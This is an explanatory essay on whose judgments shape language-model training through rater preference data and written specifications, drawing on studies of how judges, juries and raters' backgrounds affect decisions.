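# Detecting Whose Judgments Preference Data and Model Specifications Encode

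## How raters' choices and written rules shape a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing, much of it from the internet. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be useful, truthful or polite. Developers then train it further to make an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, and this later training depends on somebody's view of what a good answer looks like.

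Some of those views come from raters, the people whom companies pay to compare or score answers. Much of the literature calls them annotators or labelers. The records of their choices are preference data. Other views come from documents about how a model should behave, here called specifications. Examples are OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior, and the constitution that Anthropic has written for Claude. The people who write or approve specifications are here called rule writers.

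In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, written when the technique was still new, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) asked whose values an assistant learns when developers pool the choices of many crowdworkers. Developers had also rarely released or rigorously tested the intermediate model that turns those choices into a training signal, so outsiders usually could not inspect how the values entered.

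### From a comparison to a score

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. Raters rank possible answers. Developers combine the rankings where several raters have judged the same item. They then fit a reward model, which can score any answer, and use the scores to adjust the language model.

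Raters are asked to compare answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, that it is also far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In a typical session, the rater types a message, sees two answers from the model, picks one and continues the conversation from there. Many interfaces also record how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early interface used an eight-point scale without a midpoint, so raters could not declare a tie.

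Much of this detail disappears before training. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveys what five companies had published about the process. Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine answers to each prompt, then split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36) and dropped the ties. Meta kept more of the information for Llama 2 by requiring the reward model to score two answers further apart when a rater strongly preferred one.

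Companies usually buy preference data from vendors. The two sides agree on detailed instructions, and the data arrive in weekly batches. Lambert sketches a six-week contract worth about $500,000, in which the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. The answers that raters compare normally come from a recent version of the model in training, because preferences about another model's output are less useful for correcting this one. So a "preferred" answer is only the best of those shown, and sometimes all of them are wrong. Some preference data involve no rater. In mathematics, software can check the results and label the correct answer as preferred.

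The reward model is usually itself a language model, which developers adapt so that it takes a prompt and an answer and produces a single number, r. To connect these numbers with raters' choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73.1% and a gap of 2 gives 88.1%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its internal settings to reduce −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) across the recorded comparisons. This penalty is large when the model gave the rejected answer the higher score and small when it got the order right. The formula has no term for the rater, so two people who disagree about the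 same pair push the same score gap in opposite directions.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers add a cost for drifting away from the starting model, since otherwise the language model can slide into strange text that happens to score well. If β is the weight of that cost, the mathematical optimum has a simple form:

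new odds of answer 1 over answer 2 = old odds × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β)

The old odds are the model's odds before this step, and the reward gap determines the factor that multiplies them. When β is small, even a narrow gap changes the odds a lot.

Direct preference optimization, a method from 2023, reverses the same equation to compute the reward gap from the optimal model's odds. The gap equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old. Developers substitute that expression for r₁ − r₂ in the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the language model directly to the raters' choices, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Chalkidis found the method in later models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Because the method uses the same pooled comparisons, it raises the same question of whose judgment counts.

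### What the mix of raters does

A hypothetical example shows how much can depend on who is in the rater pool. Suppose two groups of raters compare the same two answers to a prompt. Group A leans towards answer 1, with a reward gap of +1, so 73.1% of its ratings favor that answer. Group B leans more strongly towards answer 2, with a gap of −2, so only 11.9% of its ratings favor answer 1. If the developer pools all the ratings and fits one gap, the best fit is the gap at which σ equals p, the pooled share of ratings favoring answer 1. That gap is log(p / (1 − p)).

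If 70% of the ratings come from group A, the pooled share is 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 11.9%, or 54.8%. If each group supplies half the ratings, the share falls to 42.5%. The last column of the table shows the result after the final step of training, assuming both answers were equally likely beforehand and β is 0.1.

| Ratings from group A | Pooled share for answer 1 | Learned gap | Answer 1's share of the two after training |
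|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54.8% | +0.19 | 87% |
| 50% | 42.5% | −0.30 | 5% |

The ranking reversed between the two rows only because the mix of raters changed; no rater changed their mind. Training then turned a modest difference in the pool into a nearly complete one in the output. The reversal is a composition effect, a change that comes from the mix of people whose votes are combined, not from their influence on one another. Here the ranking flips when about 62% of ratings come from group A. A developer who recruited through a different vendor could cross that threshold without noticing.

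The aggregation rule, which combines several ratings of one item into a single label, also affects the result. Suppose the developer collects three ratings per item from the 70/30 pool and keeps only the majority verdict. Answer 1 now wins 57.1% of the time, and the learned gap grows from 0.19 to 0.29, although the raters are the same. A real reward model fits many prompts at once, so experiments are needed to show how far such differences persist in practice.

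### How written rules get in

Written rules shape a model most simply through rating guidelines, the instructions that raters receive. These guidelines affect the data through the raters, who have some discretion in applying them. Guidelines can contain very little detail. For its 2022 work, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, whereas OpenAI's researchers wrote more detailed instructions and revised them during the project.

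An AI model can also do the rating instead of a person. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, people choose a set of written principles, a language model judges answers against them, and its verdicts serve as preference data. Coyne observes that such principles tend to be specific enough to carry some of their writers' preferences, while the model's interpretation of the words comes from its pretraining text. Every verdict therefore mixes two sources of judgment. AI raters appeal to developers largely because they cost far less than people and, in early studies, gave results about as good or better.

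Developers can skip the comparison and train on material derived from the rules themselves. Chalkidis describes one such technique, deliberative alignment, for models that reason at length before answering. A model generates examples of reasoning and answers that follow the developer's policies, and these examples become training data, so nobody has to write the reasoning by hand. OpenAI writes in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that reasoning allows its models to follow the specific guidelines and policies it has set.

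### Where somebody's judgment enters

Along this path, people make choices at six points, not all of them visible in the finished data:

- Developers choose the raters. OpenAI screened its early ones partly for agreement with its own researchers; Anthropic did not filter on agreement and hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd".
- Rule writers draft the rating guidelines, where wording matters. Coyne contrasts asking which answer best fits company policy with asking whether most people would find it offensive. Guidelines can also settle conflicts between goals: OpenAI told its InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness first when they labeled training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.
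- Someone or something supplies the prompts and the candidate answers. OpenAI took most prompts from its customers, while Anthropic and Meta had raters write them. No rater can prefer an answer that never appears on the screen.
- Developers pick the aggregation rule, and with it decide whether a split of 55 to 45 goes into training as a split or as a win.
- Developers pick the base model, which sets the old odds in the equation above and often supplies the reward model and the AI rater as well.
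- Rule writers compose the specification, including whatever it leaves open.

Researchers disagree about whose judgment a language model mainly encodes. Some say it is the raters', because their backgrounds and beliefs affect their labels. Others argue that many ratings are so unstable, and group identity predicts them so poorly, that the data don't reflect any particular person's or group's judgment. A third view is that the rule writers' judgment matters most, because they define what counts as good before rating begins. A fourth is that the pretrained model has the most influence, as both the starting point of training and the AI rater.

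### Who rates, on the public record

It would be easier to choose among these answers if companies said who their raters are, and they once disclosed a fair amount. According to Chalkidis, OpenAI reported about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, found through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Roughly half were in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States; three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a university degree. Anthropic's early raters all lived in the United States, and 68% were white. Anthropic also released about 160,000 of their comparisons. Meta said it had collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not give the number of raters or their demographics. Google mentioned considering gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects but did not make clear whether these included collecting preferences.

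Chalkidis graded the documentation of six model families, question by question, and found that disclosure fell sharply or stopped in releases after 2023. Trade secrecy is an obvious explanation, though Chalkidis also suggests that companies turned their attention to new capabilities and replaced much of the human work with AI feedback. Journalists have reported that companies outsource this human work around the world, mainly to poorer countries, but the companies' technical documents do not acknowledge this.

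The 2026 documents reveal little about raters beyond their existence. In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic states that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage on these workers covers fair pay and safe workplaces but gives no headcount, country or demographic breakdown. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 still listed information from "human trainers and researchers" among the model's training data, but the corresponding section for GPT-6 Astra, five months later, does not mention human trainers.

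People still help create training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company and its vendors create data, some of it with experienced professionals, and that the company also used synthetic data from three of its earlier models. At the launch, OpenAI described Astra as its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). "Supervising" could mean rating answers, watching over the training run, or both. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Open models do not resolve this, because as of 2026 none had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

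OpenAI published that summary because European Union law requires one from providers of general-purpose models, and enforcement began on August 2, 2026. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), the equivalent for Claude Opus 5, adds a few easily overlooked sources of judgment. Anthropic may train on chats that users flag with the thumbs buttons and on data from its employees' use of internal models. The summary mentions preference data but doesn't identify the people whose preferences they record. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, lists 80 such summaries. On a scale from A+ to F, it gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+, and Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C. A summary with better grades might still not identify the raters, because the official template is organized by source of data,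 with headings for public datasets, web crawling, user data and synthetic data, and has no field for who compared the answers.

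## What studies of judges show about the effect of who decides

Courts usually record which judge decided a case, while AI companies seldom disclose who rated an answer. Many courts also assign cases to judges at random. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have used these records for decades to measure how much a ruling depends on the judge. Their methods may also work for studying raters, and the problems they have found may arise there too.

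### Why a lottery helps

Suppose one judge jails 30% of defendants and another jails 15%. The first judge may be harsher or may get more serious crimes, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. If the court assigns cases at random, both judges will get about the same mix of crimes, defendants and lawyers across many cases, so a gap that persists comes from the judges.

Courts assign cases by lottery to stop litigants from picking a sympathetic judge. Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2018), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, compare the lottery with a clinical trial. If patients could choose their treatment, the wealthy and well educated would more often get the one they wanted, and they would also be more likely to recover whichever treatment they received.

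The simplest effect to look for is an individual effect, a difference in the decision that comes from who makes it, when the case is the same. For example, a teenager might be sent to a detention center because one judge rather than another was assigned the case. When several judges decide a case together, there can also be a panel effect, where one judge's vote changes because of who else is on the panel. A judge might side with a plaintiff (the person bringing the lawsuit) only when a certain colleague is there.

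Juries can show a composition effect, like the one in the earlier example of two groups of raters. *The Effect of Own-Gender Jurors on Conviction Rates* (Hoekstra and Street, 2021) studied Florida juries, which normally have six members and must be unanimous. If six jurors would each vote to convict with a probability of 95%, independently, they would convict 73.5% of the time. Replacing one of them with a juror whose probability is 80% would lower the rate to 61.9%, even though the other five vote as before. How much one unusual voter matters depends on the aggregation rule. If four votes were enough to convict, the same replacement would lower the rate only from 99.8% to 99.5%.

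### A judge sitting alone

Individual effects are easiest to see where one judge decides. Eren, Hjalmarsson and Ozturk (2026), in *Judicial Gender Match in Juvenile Courts*, examined 23,569 juvenile cases that 84 family court judges decided in South Carolina between 2002 and 2012. The state has no sentencing guidelines, so its judges have a lot of discretion. The judges rotate between counties on a schedule that court officials set before the officials know which cases will come up.

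The researchers asked whether it matters that judge and defendant are of the same gender. They took the gap between the rates at which female judges incarcerated girls and boys, and subtracted the same gap for male judges:

effect = (girls' rate − boys' rate, female judges) − (girls' rate − boys' rate, male judges)

The result was −2.6 percentage points, about 18% of the average incarceration rate. The subtraction removes general differences between girls' and boys' offenses and between female and male judges' severity. But the same number would result if female judges were lenient toward girls, if male judges were lenient toward boys, or if either were harsh toward the opposite sex.

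Eren and colleagues also checked whether cases were randomly assigned to judges. Details such as the severity of the offense and the defendant's age strongly predicted incarceration, but none of the nine they tested predicted whether the judge was a woman, as expected under random assignment. A separate test across the full range of judges indicated that the result was not due to a few extreme ones.

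The researchers could match case files to a judge only for days when one judge sat alone in the courthouse. These were about 38% of the files, and they overrepresent small counties. The unmatched cases looked much like the matched ones on the characteristics the researchers could observe.

However, two earlier studies found no effect of a gender match. One looked at the length of prison sentences in adult felony cases in Texas, the other at acquittals in Indian criminal courts. Eren and colleagues, who cite both, suggest that the type of defendant, the decision at stake and the legal system may all affect the result. The Indian result does not clearly contradict the South Carolina findings, where the match affected sentencing but made no clear difference to acquittals.

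### Judges who sit in threes

Federal appeals courts in the United States usually decide cases by majority vote in panels of three judges. In 2010, Boyd, Epstein and Martin analyzed votes from these courts in 13 areas of law in *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*. Simply comparing women's votes with men's would have confused the effect of sex with that of ideology, because the female judges were on average far more liberal. Regression, the usual way to adjust for such differences, also has trouble here because there are very few conservative women from which to estimate how such judges would vote.

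They used matching instead. For each vote by a woman, they looked for a vote by a man with a similar ideology and background, in a case from the same year with the same result in the lower court. Exact matches are rare, so they reduced the judge's characteristics to a propensity score, the predicted probability that a vote with those characteristics came from a woman, and paired the votes with the closest scores. To study panel effects, they matched men on mixed panels with men on all-male panels in the same way.

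The researchers found neither an individual effect nor a panel effect in 12 of the 13 areas. The exception was sex discrimination at work, where women were about 10 percentage points more likely than comparable men to vote for the plaintiff. Men were 12 to 14 points more likely to do so when a woman sat on the panel with them. Matching changed some of the individual results. In disability and death penalty cases, women seemed more liberal than men before matching but not after. In sex discrimination cases, a standard regression on the unmatched votes had shown no clear difference between women and men.

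Boyd and colleagues treat only the panel result as causal. A court could have put a woman on a given panel or left her off, so researchers can ask what her presence changed. Nobody can assign a judge a different sex, and a judge's ideology and career develop after sex is determined, so researchers can't treat them as background to hold fixed. The 10-point difference therefore describes how the women and men who became judges differ, without isolating the effect of sex. Party raises a similar problem because presidents choose judges partly for their politics. *The Determinants of Judicial Promotion* (Davidson, Lera and Mahari, 2026) found that political alignment with the president strongly predicts promotion to an appeals court.

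*Female Judges Matter* (Peresie, 2005) examined 556 appeals about sex discrimination and sexual harassment from 1999 to 2001. Plaintiffs won 17% of the time before all-male panels, 34% with one woman on the panel and 43% with two, although only 35 cases had two. A lone woman's vote decides the case only if the two men split, which they rarely do on these courts, as more than nine in ten decisions in an older sample were unanimous. So most of the increase from 17% to 34% must have come through the men's votes. The table gives Peresie's estimates of how likely a judge was to vote for the plaintiff, after adjusting for ideology, career, the lower court's ruling and other factors.

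| Kind of case | Male judge | Female judge | Man on an all-male panel | Man sitting with a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment | 22% | 41% | 16% | 35% |
| Sex discrimination | 17% | 28% | 11% | 30% |

In sex discrimination cases, men who sat with a woman voted for the plaintiff about as often as women did. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of an individual judge in courts where judges sit in panels. Women always sit on panels that include a woman, while about two thirds of the men's votes in Peresie's data came from all-male panels, so comparing women with men partly compares different kinds of panels. Judges on a panel can also influence each other to vote alike, which can hide differences between them. Neither problem arises when a judge sits alone, as in South Carolina.

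Peresie found an effect in sexual harassment cases, but Boyd and colleagues did not. Boyd and colleagues covered a longer period and used matching, while Peresie used regression and deliberately included unpublished rulings. Courts publish only some of their decisions, so a study limited to published opinions can miss routine cases in which any three judges would have agreed. It can therefore exaggerate how much the outcome depends on who is on the panel.

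Other ways of choosing cases can hide an effect. A study by Crowe found no influence of women judges on their male colleagues. Peresie later criticized it for looking only at decisions with a dissent, where men and women were less likely to agree to begin with. Settlements may also hide some of the effect. Boyd and colleagues point out that an employer who sees a woman on the panel has more reason to settle, which would remove some of the plaintiffs' best cases from the data.

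Colleagues' ideology and race, as well as their sex, can influence a judge's vote. Peresie cites a 1997 study by Revesz of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in which the ideology of a judge's colleagues predicted the judge's vote better than the judge's own ideology. In 2004, Sunstein and coauthors observed that colleagues' ideology influenced judges' votes in appeals courts across the country. Kastellec reported in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (2013) that adding one Black judge to a panel nearly ensured that it would vote for an affirmative action program.

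### Why colleagues change each other's votes

Boyd and colleagues compared four accounts of how women judge, each with its own predictions.

| Account | Do women and men vote differently? | Does a woman's presence change men's votes? |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men see the world differently | Yes, in most areas of law | No |
| Female judges represent women's interests | Yes, on issues that concern women broadly | No |
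| Women have relevant information from experience | Yes, mainly in sex discrimination at work | Yes, in the same cases |
| Shared training and constraints outweigh sex | No | No |

Their results fit only the account based on information. On this view, many female judges know from their own careers what discrimination at work looks like, and male colleagues trust that knowledge more than what they know themselves. A female judge doesn't have to argue the point, because her vote or even her presence may be enough of a cue.

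Peresie lists four mechanisms, which could operate together. Judges may deliberate and settle on a compromise that includes the woman's view. Men may defer to a woman in cases about sex. Judges may bargain, with one giving way in one case in return for support in another. A woman's presence may also restrain men who would otherwise lean against plaintiffs.

Reluctance to dissent could also play a part. A dissent takes work and can strain relations, so a judge who mildly disagrees may go along. This readily explains why one judge would yield to two. In these cases, however, two men moved toward one woman, and a majority has no need to yield unless it wants to avoid her dissent. It might want to if a dissent would draw attention to a weak ruling, which Cross and Tiller called "whistleblowing" in their 1998 study of the Washington court.

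The evidence does not separate these explanations well. Panels with two women and one man would help to show whether an outnumbered man goes along, but Boyd and colleagues had too few of them to analyze. A woman can pass on a different view only in cases where she has one, so individual and panel effects should appear in the same cases whether she does it through bargaining or shared information. Peresie's additional checks rule out a little more. Leaving out the four women who sat most often barely changed the results, so a few persuasive people did not produce them. Conservative men also moved as much as liberal ones.

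### Juries

Lawyers on both sides can reject jurors, so the final jury is not chosen at random. A skilled defense lawyer might get both a friendlier jury and an acquittal, and the jury's makeup would then seem to explain a result that came from the lawyer's skill. Researchers avoid this problem by studying the pool of potential jurors instead, which the court draws at random.

Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson used this approach in 2012 to study race in 785 felony cases. Hoekstra and Street report that the study found that having at least one Black person in the jury pool lowered the conviction rate of Black defendants relative to white defendants by about 17 percentage points.

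Hoekstra and Street applied the idea to gender, using data on 2,937 charges from 2014 to 2016 in two large Florida counties. These counties also put each jury pool in random order, and the first six people whom neither side removes become the jury. In a pool of 30, the first person had a 38% chance of serving and the last a 2% chance. Hoekstra and Street added up these chances for the women in each pool to get the expected number of women on the jury. This expected number had almost no relation to the facts of the case, while the number of women who actually served had some relation to them.

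Across all charges, one more juror of the defendant's own gender lowered the conviction rate by an estimated 3.8 percentage points or less, too little to distinguish from zero. There was also no clear effect for driving, property or violent offenses. But on drug charges, the extra juror lowered the rate by an estimated 30 to 36 points, mostly because of how juries treated female defendants. That is a very large effect for one juror out of six, even when the verdict must be unanimous.

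Hoekstra and Street's drug result held after they adjusted for having tested six categories of charge, any of which could have produced a striking result by luck. It was weaker in another check, in which they randomly reassigned jurors' genders 10,000 times. In their most demanding model, about 6.6% of these reassignments gave a result at least as extreme. Only 16% of defendants in the data were women, so the precise size of the effect is less reliable than its direction.

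### Was it really a lottery?

Chilton and Levy (2015), in *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*, tested whether appeals courts form their panels at random, as researchers had often assumed. They simulated over a billion random panels using the judges who were actually sitting, then compared how Republican appointees were spread across these and more than 10,000 real panels from 12 courts. In several courts, the real distribution did not match the simulated one. Chilton and Levy were roughly 97% confident that chance alone could not explain the overall pattern.

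They do not suspect wrongdoing. Panel assignments can depart from randomness because courts space out judges' sittings, allow for vacations and accommodate semi-retired judges who help with the workload. Levy's *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* argues that a court can have valid reasons for such departures, and that few people have explained why randomness is valuable.

Courts assign judges to panels in one step and cases to those panels in another. Chilton and Levy say others had examined the second step more deeply, including Hall in *Randomness Reconsidered* (2010). Nonrandom assignment at either step can mislead a researcher. If liberal men sat with women more often than conservative men did, the researcher could mistake their votes for a panel effect. If strong discrimination claims tended to go to mixed panels, the researcher would attribute to the women on them results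 that came from the strength of the claims. A vacation schedule could easily cause the first problem but seems unlikely to cause the second.

Boyd and colleagues had already doubted that the "wheel" appeals courts use to assign judges to panels was truly random, which is one reason they matched votes before comparing them. Their panel data were fairly well balanced even before matching, so the imperfectly random assignment had produced much of the balance that matching was meant to provide.

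Other courts depart from random assignment to varying degrees. Brazil's Supreme Court uses a secret algorithm that is supposed to assign cases at random while evening out the workload. Marcondes and colleagues analyzed about 625,000 assignments and found that the justices' seats had unequal chances of receiving a case in 13 of 14 case classes, though the differences were mostly small. Some of that inequality may be legitimate, because related cases go to the same justice and the data did not identify those cases.

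The problem was more serious in Philadelphia's eviction court. In *How Eviction Court Governs*, Papamichalis and Ruane (2026) could link about 54,000 cases to a judge. Within broad groups of cases, different judges heard different kinds of case, and when the researchers narrowed the groups to make the cases comparable, too few cases remained. Judges' results did differ, but Papamichalis and Ruane declined to attribute the differences to the judges themselves.

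### Each judge's own record

Grouping judges by sex or party misses differences between judges of the same sex and party. Researchers using a leniency design instead measure how often each decider says yes, then use chance assignment to lenient or strict deciders to estimate how the decision affects people's lives.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2025), in *Leniency Designs*, explain it with patent examiners. To find out whether a patent makes a startup more inventive, one can't just compare firms that got patents with firms that didn't, since better firms tend to file stronger applications. Suppose instead that a coin flip sends each application to a soft examiner, who grants 70%, or a tough one, who grants 50%. Suppose also that the soft examiner's firms later file 3.0 further applications on average, and the tough one's 2.6. These figures are made up, but the calculation is the real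 one:

effect of a patent = (3.0 − 2.6) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 2 further applications

The lenient examiner grants patents to 20 more firms in every 100, and the whole difference in later applications must come from those firms.

That last step relies on two assumptions besides random assignment. One is exclusion, which means that the examiner affects the later outcome only through the decision to grant or refuse. An examiner who also gave firms useful advice would violate it. Judges are likely to violate it because they make several decisions in each case. A judge who jails more defendants may also impose longer sentences or stricter probation. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) found that court data failed a joint test of the design's assumptions. As a remedy, it proposes a weaker form of exclusion, under which other punishments may vary with a judge's recorded characteristics,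 such as minority status, but not between judges who share those characteristics.

Monotonicity means that deciders differ only in the threshold they apply. If a strict judge would release someone, a more lenient judge must release that person too. A judge who is easy on drug offenses and hard on assault breaks this rule. So do judges whose order of severity depends on the defendant. Eren and colleagues found signs of this in how female judges ranked in severity against male judges, which differed between boys and girls as defendants.

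A milder assumption, average monotonicity, allows some reversals as long as each person would still tend to do better with more lenient judges overall. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show how to test it. They also cite Sigstad, who studied panels in which several judges vote on the same case and found that judges often violate the strict assumption but that the resulting bias is small.

Leniency is also hard to measure. Even if all judges were identical, some would look severe after an unlucky run of cases. In the South Carolina data that Eren and colleagues used, measured leniency had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points across judges. Chance alone would produce swings of roughly 2 points for a judge with the average load of about 280 cases. Much of the observed spread could therefore be noise, though there would be less noise for judges with more cases.

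Noise also causes bias when a researcher uses the measure to estimate effects. A judge's record includes the case under study, so whatever made that case unusual affects the judge's score. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend computing the score for each case from the judge's other cases. Without that step, roughly 1/F of the original bias remains, where F is a statistic that grows as the judge's identity predicts decisions more strongly. At an F of 10, about a tenth of the bias remains.

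### Effects in particular kinds of case

The effects of a decider's sex or race tend to appear in cases where that trait is obviously relevant. Boyd and colleagues found sex effects in one of 13 areas. Peresie found large sex effects in sex discrimination and harassment cases, but no significant difference between all-male and mixed panels in 367 race discrimination cases from the same years. Kastellec's result for race came from affirmative action cases. Hoekstra and Street also describe a study of English juries, which first admitted women after the First World War. Overall conviction rates did not change, but convictions rose for sex offenses, and for violent crimes against women relative to those against men.

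A list like this could arise partly by chance. A researcher who tests 13 areas at the usual 5% threshold has a 49% chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent. The sex discrimination finding is more credible than this calculation suggests, because an existing theory had predicted an effect in that area specifically, and both the individual and panel effects appeared there. The Florida drug result was not predicted in this way, and it is not obvious why gender should matter for drug charges but not for theft.

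Some of the null results are also weaker than they look. To compare women with men after matching, Boyd and colleagues had 890 votes on disability law, enough to make a large difference unlikely, but only 58 on campaign finance, where they could easily have missed a sizable effect. Averaging over all cases can also hide an effect. Hoekstra and Street found no detectable difference by jurors' gender overall, but did find one when they looked beyond the overall figure.

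## The view that raters' backgrounds and beliefs shape the labels

A court gives each case to one judge or one panel, so nobody learns how another would have decided it. Researchers who study raters can show the same item to a hundred people, so differences between items can't explain any disagreement, and the researchers don't need to assign items at random. Raters also usually work alone, which rules out panel effects. But researchers can't assign anyone a race, an upbringing or a conviction, just as they couldn't assign judges' sex.

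On this view, much of the disagreement between raters comes from their different experiences and values rather than from error, so a dataset reflects the outlook of whoever labeled it. Some researchers call that outlook "positionality". In *From Bias to Positionality*, Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) use the word to cover beliefs, values and ideology as well as race and gender. They prefer it to "bias", which implies a departure from a neutral standard.

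### Toxic language

Some of the clearest evidence comes from research on toxic posts. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five contained swearing. The raters scored how offensive and how racist each post was, then answered questions about their attitudes, politics and background.

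The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with offensiveness ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The figures for gender and race were converted from the group differences in the study.

| Trait of the rater | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses racist beliefs | −0.51 | no clear link |
| Thinks hate speech does harm | +0.45 | no clear link |
| Values the freedom to offend | −0.39 | no clear link |
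| Conservative rather than liberal | −0.37 | +0.17 |
| Holds traditional values | −0.21 | +0.25 |
| Woman rather than man | +0.16 | no clear link |
| Black rather than White | +0.10 | no clear link |

Beliefs predicted the ratings of anti-Black posts much better than race or gender did. Conservative raters found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did but the swearing more offensive, so neither group was stricter across the board. This kind of reversal breaks monotonicity in studies of judges, and a single strictness score for each rater would hide much of how raters differ.

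Raters' beliefs and race were only weakly linked to how they rated the posts in African American English. Raters who endorsed racist beliefs scored these posts as slightly more racist (0.09), and White and Black raters did not clearly differ in how offensive they found them.

Sap and colleagues' first study used only fifteen handpicked posts, so they ran a second with 571 posts and 173 raters. Each post went to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black raters, so all three groups judged the same posts, though individual raters did not. The main pattern for anti-Black posts held, but the links were weaker, which is unsurprising because this time the researchers measured each attitude with a single question.

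Sap and colleagues then compared the raters' scores with those of Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, the detector's scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they call this part of the work a pilot. They also did not study the people who labeled the detector's training data, so the comparison can't show why its scores were closer to one group's ratings.

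### Whose views do finished datasets match?

Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, measured who agreed with the labels in existing datasets. They recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. The volunteers re-rated 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset of judgments about everyday behavior, and 300 from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. The researchers averaged each demographic group's ratings for each item and correlated these averages with the original labels.

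Native English speakers' judgments correlated with the Social Chemistry labels at 0.76 and with the Dynahate labels at 0.70, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for other volunteers. Volunteers who were White, college-educated or younger also tended to match the labels well. The original labelers of both datasets were mostly White women, largely American for Social Chemistry and British for Dynahate. Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets tend to match the people who made them.

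However, part of the gap between groups is a statistical artifact. Averages over more people are less noisy, so they tend to correlate better with other measures. White volunteers supplied about ten ratings per Social Chemistry item and Black volunteers fewer than two. A rough correction, based on how well the members of each group agreed with one another, suggests that this difference alone could produce the whole gap between White volunteers (0.73) and Black volunteers (0.61). The same correction removes less than half of the gap between native and non-native English speakers, so that finding is more reliable.

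The volunteers did not all see the same items. Each rated about 18 behaviors or 10 possibly hateful statements on average, and the method description does not mention random assignment. The study also measured demographic categories rather than beliefs, which Santy and colleagues name as a limitation. They suggest that a person's attitudes may be a more reliable guide.

### A hundred raters for every conversation

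*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety ratings of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. These conversations are more like the answers that AI raters and human raters now compare than toxic posts are. Most projects of this kind use three to five raters per conversation. In the main part of DICES, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104 ratings of every conversation. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the United States who each saw only some of the conversations.

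Raters in the main part answered 16 questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made that rater's rating of the conversation unsafe. About 60% of the ratings were saf, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The company's own safety experts, who also define its rating guidelines, judged the same conversations. They disagreed with the majority of raters in 34% of cases, nearly always because the expert saw a danger that most raters did not.

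In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the person returns. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that generations of racial violence explain the difference. That is plausible, but they chose the example from 350 conversations, and with groups this small, chance alone could produce a gap that wide in several of them.

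Their main analysis is more cautious. It covers both parts of the dataset, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, and uses a statistical model that gives each rater and each conversation its own baseline. Neither race nor gender alone made a clear difference once the model accounted for the other traits. Combinations of traits did:

- East Asian women were about 54% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to do so.
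- The predicted chance that an Indigenous rater would call a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for those that experts considered benign to 53% for the most extreme. For White raters the rise was 11 percentage points.

Only ten raters were Indigenous, so the second result could depend on a few individuals. The paper also contradicts itself about age, reporting in one passage that older raters gave fewer safe ratings and in another that younger raters gave more unsafe ones. Adding the combinations barely improved the model's predictions overall.

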